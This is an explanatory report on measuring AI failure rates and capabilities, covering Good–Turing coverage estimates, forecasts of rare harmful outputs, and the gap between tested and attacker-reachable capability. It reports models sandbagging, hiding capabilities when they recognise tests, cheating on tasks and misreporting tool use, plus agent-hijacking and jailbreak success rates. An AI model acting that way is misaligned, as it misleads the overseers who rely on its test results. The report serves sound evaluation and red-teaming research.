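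Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, 2025). Turing's justification is lost, but a short calculation shows why the method works. If a failure type has probability p on each test, the chance that n tests miss it and the next one finds it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n tests is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which becomes p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ after dividing by n. These differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare type. Adding them up over all types gives the estimate, without the tester needing to know how many types there are or how common each one is.

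Suppose that testers draw 1,000 prompts independently and find 12 failure types that appear once each. The estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new type of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, which is about one prompt in 83. Fixing the 12 known types would not lower this figure unless the fixes also prevented unknown ones.

The uncertainty also depends on k₂, the number of types seen exactly twice. One of the 95% intervals that Chang and colleagues examine is:

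k₁/n ± 1.96 × √(k₁ + 2k₂) / n

With six types seen twice, the interval runs from 0.24% to 2.2%. This formula is approximate and works best when the counts are not too small. A guarantee from 2003, restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), holds for any mix of types as long as the samples are independent, but with 1,000 tests it only puts the true figure below about 17%. If no failures appear, the estimate is zero, though the true figure may be higher. Chang and colleagues' interval for small counts then runs from 0 to 0.37%, which is similar to the zero-failure bound.

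The 1.2% is a share of future prompts. It could come from one unseen type of failure or from thousands, and those failures could be trivial or lethal. The estimate also depends on how testers group failures into types. A fuzzing tool can sort crashes by where they occur in the code, but with a language model, a person or a grading program has to judge whether two bad answers are the same type of failure. If testers sorted the 12 one-off failures into three broad categories of four, no type would appear only once and the estimate would fall to zero, even though the model would be no safer. The zero would mean only that failures outside those broad categories are improbable.

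Böhme tested the estimates by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the tests accumulated, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly on the basis of earlier results. This is encouraging, but the estimates predicted what the same kind of fuzzer would find if it kept running. Human red teamers adapt much more than a fuzzer does, so their messages are even less like independent tests.

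### Whose inputs the estimate describes

A developer deciding whether to release software wants to know which defects users will encounter, and these may be quite different from the ones a fuzzer finds. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction, k₁/n, to reports from beta testers. A defect on the sign-in screen then counts for more than one in an obscure menu, because more users reach it.

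The fraction, which they present as a conservative upper bound, is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, samples of 25 encounters gave an average estimate of 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. With 100 encounters, it was too low in 11%. A developer has only one sample, so a safe bound needs a margin for chance.

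The data must also record how many users encountered each defect. Public bug archives usually don't, because people file most defects only once, however many users they affect, so nearly every defect looks as if only one user encountered it. n must also include users who encountered no defects, or the fraction will describe defect reports instead of users. The calculation does not account for severity.

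AI developers can approximate real use before release by replaying old conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's reply from a recent conversation and has the new model write a new one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, using automatic graders to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They finalised their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, although the predictions included a software correction made after the model's release.

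For adversarial testing, OpenAI also keeps sets of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These were little better than chance at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, and for which both methods gave a prediction, the challenging prompts got the direction of change right in 7 of 13 cases and the replays in 12 of 13.

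The replays were less successful at predicting exact rates. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model sometimes used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the replays predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. On the accuracy measure chosen in advance, the replays were also no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, not to changes in what users asked.

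Models also seem to have trouble telling a replay from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all of the traditional tests. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, this gives replays a substantial advantage over traditional tests.

But replays are of little use for rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages, and still considers red teaming necessary for rare, severe ones. The study also excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so it may well have left out people planning serious misuse.

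Attackers also undermine a coverage estimate because they choose their prompts deliberately. Suppose a type of failure has a one in a million chance of appearing on each of the testers' prompts. It adds almost nothing to the estimated 1.2%, but an attacker who discovers it, or reads about it, can cause it with nearly every prompt. The Good–Turing estimate weights each failure by how often the testers' method of choosing prompts would produce it, and those weights do not apply to someone who is looking for the failure.

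The same problem arises when testers search for failures on purpose. As Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), automated red teaming concentrates on prompts that produce severe failures, so its results do not show how probable those failures are among prompts in general. Their method searches for severe failures while keeping track of their probability. It starts with a random sample of prompts, keeps the worst fraction, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept by the fraction of the last set that passes a chosen severity threshold gives the probability of a failure that severe. If three rounds each keep a tenth, and half of the last set passes the threshold, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000.

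Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts the search started from, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use. A claim that "the model fails once in a million prompts" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which prompts.

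### Forecasting the worst query

Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next input will reveal something new, but a product may receive a thousand or a million times as many inputs as its testers tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to extrapolate to these larger numbers, even when no test query has produced a failure.

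The method relies on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to that query shows the behaviour being tested for. Two queries may both have produced only refusals in testing, even though one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer and the other has a 1 in a trillion chance. The first is much more likely to produce a dangerous answer, but a count of failures would be zero for both.

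Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. On this line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

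Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. These are roughly the probabilities for the worst query in 1,000 and the worst in 100. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2 as the number of queries rises from 100 to 1,000, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps falling by that factor with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. Sending that last query 60 times would produce about one dangerous answer on average, whereas the worst query in the original test would have to be sent 10,000 times.

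For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 pieces of dangerous information about chemical and biological agents. They had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries for each one, and discarded any query that already contained the key word of the answer. They mostly calculated the probability that the model under test would produce a specific sentence containing the information, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

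The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Meaning | Fit to the ten highest scores | Simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among all the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

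The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. A forecast that is too low could give a developer false confidence.

Some forecasts were far off. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors may matter little in practice, since confusing one chance in a billion with one in a trillion would rarely change a decision. The average error was also smaller in larger tests, falling from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

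Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be over 99%. A developer who looked only for queries that reliably produce harmful answers would miss this risk.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to actual misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere in them. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also forecast fairly well whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving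 answers to multiple-choice questions. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice.

All these results assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing the model's responses, or users who find new applications for a more capable model. They extrapolated by less than three orders of magnitude, and only to query sets small enough to check. A forecast for a billion queries would depend on the linear trend holding far beyond that range. The models all date from 2024, so the accuracy figures may not apply to current ones.

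### Later tests of the forecasts

The method did worse on prompts from real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It forecast the highest probability, across a larger later set of prompts, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the later set was only about eight times the size of the test.

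Schwarzer and Niekum identify several sources of error. Chance affects which high scores appear in the test, and with ten scores this tends to make forecasts too high, which fits the pattern in Jones and colleagues' results. The true scores may also curve away from the line, in either direction. The most serious problem for a safety claim arises when the test misses a rare kind of input, because the line then describes only the ordinary inputs and the forecast can be far too low.

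In a task built to demonstrate this, a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were of an unusually effective kind. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of them, while a later set of 891 usually included at least one. When all 44 prompts were ordinary, no analysis of them could reliably predict what the more effective kind would do.

A change in the mix of inputs also makes forecasts less accurate. When the test contained only the mildest prompts and the later set contained only the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the number of queries is large enough. A developer therefore can't justify a forecast about extremes just by showing that the test prompts resemble real ones on average.

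They propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password task. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it about threefold. Like any training against a test, this could improve the scores without making the model safer, so they recommend checking the result with measurements that the training never used.

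Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. Angell and colleagues address this by making a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sampling from it, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

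They then used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was a fairly easy test. They split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" requests were new versions of requests already in the test. The second set was also only a little over twice the size of the first. The result supports their way of measuring each query's risk more than it supports forecasts about new kinds of attack.

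### What a coverage argument has to state

To interpret a claim that "coverage was good", a risk assessor first needs to know where the inputs came from and whose behaviour they represent. Last month's conversations can support an estimate of the failures ordinary users will encounter next month, if the product and its users have not changed much. A red team's prompts support an estimate of what the same team would find if it continued, but only if its attempts were reasonably independent.

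The developer should report the number of independent tests, how many answers the model gave to each input, and how the testers sorted failures into types. If the developer also reports how many types appeared once and how many appeared twice, an assessor can calculate the Good–Turing estimate and its interval. It is better to report these counts separately for severe failures, because a large number of minor ones could dominate the total.

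To support a forecast that goes beyond the test, the developer should state how many times larger the expected use is than the test, what shape the forecast assumes for the highest scores, and how accurate earlier forecasts were. OpenAI's replays are useful for checking accuracy because the company can compare each prediction with what happened after release.

For accidents, the assessor can multiply the estimated rate of unseen failures by the number of ordinary uses. A rate of 1.2% would mean about 12,000 unseen failures in a million similar requests, and the assessor would still have to estimate how many of them cause harm. For deliberate misuse, the 1.2% does not estimate the chance that safeguards will fail, because it came from people who were not trying to get past them. The assessor would need evidence about how much effort a determined attacker needs to find a failure.

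## Experiments on the elicitation gap: how much testers miss

Testers choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget for a test, and an attacker may choose differently. Researchers can measure how much these choices matter by varying them while keeping the model fixed. In several such experiments, the same model went from a low score to a nearly perfect one.

### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

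A test can confirm that a model has a capability but can't rule one out, so a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Further training or better supporting software might raise the score. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that testers have no principled way to tell when they have elicited a model's full capabilities.

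The argument can be written as a comparison of two sets. Let s(e) be the score a model reaches with method e, where a method is a combination of prompts, tools, attempts and training. If testers try the methods in a set T, and an attacker has the methods in a set A, then:

C(T) = the highest s(e) for any e in T

C(A) = the highest s(e) for any e in A

elicitation gap = C(A) − C(T)

C(T) cannot exceed the model's full capability, because T is only part of everything anyone could try. C(T) is an upper bound on what the attacker can get only if T contains every method in A, or something at least as good.

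Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle meet this condition for human misuse. Developers can give testers a version of the model without safety training, or let them train the model for the dangerous task, and most attackers can do neither. But testers lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but a government's experts may be better than testers, and how much better is classified. The condition is even harder to meet for a model that pursues its own aims, because the model might use abilities that no human tester has found.

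On CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. With better supporting software from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. If an assessor had used these success rates for m, the chance that the model can supply help that matters, the estimated risk would have been 14 times higher with the 71% figure than with the 5% figure.

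Near misses are also hard to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model can learn from material in the conversation, so one that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task may succeed once a user supplies the right examples.

Test results set a lower bound on a model's ability only for the tasks tested, which may be poor stand-ins for real ones. The successes must also be genuine, because passing a task by cheating is no evidence that the model has the skill. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5 before its release, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

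### The same model on two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The games are harmless, but the benchmark is relevant to the elicitation gap because its organisers publish two scores for the same model.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features the developer built for this.

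The choice of setup can change which model looks stronger. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.7%. Faisal reports that on the standard setup, Fable scores 81.2% and GPT-6.2 scores 70.3%.

Better elicitation can cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup for about $26,000 and 99.9% on the adapted one for about $19,000.

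A score that levels off as testers increase one kind of effort may still rise sharply when they try another. In the same results, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting from medium to high on the standard setup added 16 points, the next step up added 4.5, and the last added 3.4. A tester who saw these shrinking gains might have concluded that the model's limit was not far above 63%. On the adapted setup, the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including the one with no reasoning.

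OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark under the official setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

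The model could score far higher than 38.3%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 95.35% from GPT-5.6 Sol without changing its weights. Their software has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened in the game so far, and use it to plan. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result. OpenAI's engineers were changing two settings, not trying for the highest possible score, but they knew the model well and still scored 57 points lower.

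Software like this may add ability to the model instead of revealing what was there. This distinction matters for comparing models, and ARC Prize keeps the standard setup partly because it treats every developer's model alike. It matters much less for misuse, since an attacker will use whatever combination of model and software works. A risk assessor should therefore want the score from the best setup that the attackers in the threat model could build or download.

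### Larger budgets

A model working through a long task produces text as it plans, uses tools and corrects its mistakes. Testers usually limit this text to a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found that testers need high token limits to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports.

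AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, so a test that stopped earlier would have recorded them as failures.

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On the narrow cybersecurity tasks, the time horizon of the best current models rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

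When testers give a model a small token budget, they miss its most demanding abilities first. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Capping tokens therefore has much the same effect as capping the length of the tasks a model can complete in the test, whatever its ability.

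More compute does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. If so, this part of the elicitation gap may be smaller for advice about laboratory work than for cyberattacks, though one medical benchmark is weak evidence for that.

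AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, readers can tell that the last score understates what someone with a larger budget could get from the model. AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete harder tasks.

Some failures are unrelated to budget or ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test-run records that found problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a task, or cannot get a tool to work, scores the same as one that lacks the skill. Reading the records takes fairly little effort and can reveal such cases before anyone treats the score as a measure of capability.

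### New attacks and repeated attempts

Safeguards can also look stronger than they are when testers make too little effort. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In agent hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The institute used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, to test agents running on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

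The new version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and British government red teamers then wrote attacks specifically for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in one simulated workplace and measured success on others, so the 81% doesn't just reflect cases they had practised on. The attacks also worked in the three other workplaces. The 11% result was good evidence that the update stopped old attacks, but almost no evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

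In another test, CAISI selected five harmful tasks and tried each attack 25 times instead of once. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so the chances must have varied greatly between cases. An attack has at least an even chance of failing all 25 times only if its chance of success on each try is about 2.7% or less. Repeated tries therefore succeed quickly in some cases and make little difference in others, and an assessor cannot tell from a single average which cases those are.

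The average also combines tasks with very different consequences, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. CAISI found a low success rate for the theft but warns against ignoring it, because the damage would be much greater. An assessor needs a separate f, the chance that safeguards fail, for each kind of harm and each number of attempts an attacker could make.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

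In most tests, nobody knows how well the model would do with perfect elicitation, so testers can't tell how much of the gap an improvement has closed. To avoid this problem, researchers deliberately hide a capability by training a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. They then compare the model's score with the password to the best score other people can get without it.

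One early result was encouraging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden capability, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often worked without demonstrations, but it was less reliable and requires someone who can recognise a good answer.

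In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during an evaluation. A red team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three had odd habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives, that might arouse suspicion but did not affect their scores. A blue team then had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of them.

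The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still worse than guessing.

Recovering the capability was much easier than deciding whether a model had been hiding it. The table gives the results for each method.

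| Method | Hidden capability recovered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Unreliably | Failed on models trained to imitate a weaker model |
| Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task | Fully, in every sandbagging model | Also improved some harmless models |
| Training on demonstrations of other tasks | No | Models could sandbag on some tasks and not others |
| Training the model not to refuse | No | The models gave poor answers without refusing |

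The third row seems to conflict with the 2024 result, in which demonstrations from a restricted domain often worked. One likely reason is that Taylor and colleagues' red team chose both the models and the tasks to defeat the testers. Testers who have demonstrations for only part of a dangerous field should not assume that training a model on them will reveal its abilities in the rest of the field.

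Researchers can also make the hidden capability harder to reach. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used one model trained to give wrong answers without the password, and another with additional training that also altered its internal processing. The study started from a simple method that requires no training or demonstrations and recovers only part of the capability. It did not use the password to look for the capability, because an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation.

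All these experiments share a weakness as evidence about real models, because a capability that someone hid behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model conceals for its own reasons, as Taylor and colleagues warn. The two sandbagging models in their final game also came from a single base model, and the tests had clear right answers. Ten models and one blue team are too few to establish a general detection rate.

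### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Training recovers more of a model's capability than prompting does, so a developer can use it to look for the worst case. Testers fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task itself, then measure how well it does. This is especially relevant when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can do the same training and also remove the model's refusals.

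If the trained model still falls short of a dangerous level, that is evidence that an attacker with similar data, skill and computing power could not reach that level by the same route. This is much stronger evidence than a failed prompt, but someone with better data or better supporting software could go further. If the model's weights stay private, the test may well be more severe than anything a customer could do, but that no longer holds if the weights leak.

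The improvement that Taylor and colleagues saw in harmless models makes it harder to catch a model that sandbags, because training can teach a skill as well as reveal it. This distinction hardly matters for worst-case testing. If a few demonstrations can give the model a dangerous skill, and attackers can obtain them, the risk estimate should include that skill whether or not the model already had it.

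The cost of fine-tuning depends mostly on the data. One demonstration was enough in the auditing game, but a stronger model wrote it, and it was a correct answer to a question with a known answer. Demonstrations of a dangerous laboratory procedure would have to come from experts and would need strict security. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that testers can't write demonstrations of an attack that no human has thought of, so this kind of fine-tuning may miss abilities beyond those of the people who supply the data.

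### Models that notice tests

A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Taylor and colleagues cite experiments in which models lowered their performance to match that of a weaker model. A model can also underperform without planning to because of careless training, for example if a developer tries to remove a dangerous capability but only suppresses it.

This possibility limits how much any number of clean tests can prove. Suppose that an unsafe model would pass a test 10% of the time if it tried its best, and that an acceptable model always passes. A clean test then favours "acceptable" by 10 to 1, and two independent ones favour it by 100 to 1. Now let h be the chance that an unsafe model recognises tests of this kind and hides the capability in all of them. The chance that it passes n tests becomes:

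h + (1 − h) × 0.1ⁿ

If h is 20%, one clean test favours "acceptable" by only 3.6 to 1, and two favour it by 4.8 to 1. More clean tests can never raise the ratio above 5 to 1, because the formula cannot fall below h. Any stronger support for "acceptable" has to come from evidence that h is small.

METR asked for such evidence when it evaluated GPT-5, by giving OpenAI an assurance checklist. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. The automated review that caught the model cheating also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. A tester who can only send prompts to the finished product has neither kind of evidence. The checklist also depends on the developer answering fully and accurately.

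Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model needs to reason in order to misbehave. In a separate study, METR gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. But the sandbagging models in the auditing game had learned to underperform directly through training, so they had no plan to write down, and monitoring their reasoning would have been little help.

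METR raised the same concern about tests of a model's intentions in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

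### How large a safety margin should be

If a test gives a lower bound, one remedy is to treat the model as somewhat more capable than its score indicates. The European Code of Practice requires such a margin. Barnett and Thiergart agree that protective measures have to go beyond the capabilities that testers have demonstrated, but they doubt that anyone can say how far. The experiments in this table suggest why the size of the margin is hard to determine.

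| Model and test | What changed | Before | After | Points added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, software flaws | Supporting software | 5% | 71% | 66 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hijacking | Attacks written for the model | 11% | 81% | 70 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | Two settings | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | New supporting software | 13.3% | 95.35% | 82 | 7.2 |
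| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Adapted setup | 70.3% | 100% | 30 | 1.4 |

A margin of 30 points would have been enough for GPT-6.2 Astra. Adding 30 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's first score would have predicted about 43%, less than half of what Zeng and colleagues reached. A margin of 82 points would cover every row, but any model that scored above 18% would then be treated as scoring 100%, and the test could no longer distinguish a weak model from a strong one. Multiplying the first score works no better, because a factor of 14 treats every score above about 7% as perfect, and a score of zero stays at zero whatever the factor.

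An assessor also can't simply average these gaps. They include only improvements that somebody found and published, and large ones attract more attention, so the typical gap may be smaller. But each "after" score is a lower bound unless it is 100%, so the true gaps may be larger, and nobody knows which error is greater.

A margin based on effort is easier to defend. Suppose testers expect attackers to have ten times the token budget used in the test. In AISI's cybersecurity tasks, using 20 times as many tokens made the time horizon seven times as long. If that relationship continued, a further tenfold increase would multiply the horizon by about 4.5, from 14 hours to roughly 60 at 500 million tokens. The developer would then choose safeguards for a model that can do 60-hour tasks. This calculation uses only two data points from one field, but testers can check it by running part of the test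 at the larger budget. It covers attackers who use more tokens with the same methods, but not attackers who invent better ones.

Developers also use margins to allow for progress between evaluations. They test for a milder "precursor" skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and count on having time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart find this approach in early safety policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They object that the dangerous skill may appear sooner than expected, or at the same time as the precursor. A better elicitation method could reveal both skills at once in a model that the developer had already tested.

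The measured speed of progress also depends on testers' effort. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the time horizon in cybersecurity grew about 60% faster when it gave models 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A margin that a developer sized to last six months on the low-budget trend would last less than four on the high-budget trend.

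## Attack campaigns and public competitions: what success rates measure

An attack success rate depends on both the model and how hard the attackers tried. The same model might have a rate of 20% when attackers make one attempt per request and 80% when they make fifty. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

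### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as a poll estimates how a country would vote. The threat model defines what is being estimated by specifying the attackers' resources and knowledge, the range of goals they pursue, and what counts as success. In the test, a list of harmful requests represents the goals, and a judge applies the criterion for success, often imperfectly. A rule then combines all the attempts at one request into a single verdict.

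Studies of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, usually report "attack success rate" as the share of requests for which the attackers got what they wanted, although the term sounds like the share of individual attempts that succeed. Readers can therefore easily miss the rule for combining attempts at the same request. If that rule accepts any success, one harmful answer in 400 makes the whole request a success.

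The paper draws a parallel with clinical trials. Suppose that 65% of trial patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Concluding that the new treatment is better requires generalizing from these patients to others. It also requires measuring the same outcome in both groups. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would be misleading, however large the trial. Even a fair comparison of survival would leave out side effects and cost.

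Comparing attack success rates is meaningful if two conditions are met. The quantities being measured must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), unlike, for example, two-year and three-year survival rates in medicine. Each rate must also measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). Error bars do not show whether either condition is met, because they describe only the variation due to chance.

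### Repeated attempts and imperfect judges

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues as an example of an incoherent comparison. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival on Meta's Llama 2 13B. However, its own method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival method generated only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%, so the study could not show which method was better.

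To find out how much repetition alone contributes, Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings that varied how randomly the models chose their words. They drew 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made success less likely for many requests but raised others from practically no chance to a small one. A 2% chance per answer gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

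They then sent each of 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B 50 times, without any disguise. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, and these models are now old. But an attacker who only repeats a request may do about as well as one with a sophisticated method, so a study of a new method needs to show that it works better than repetition.

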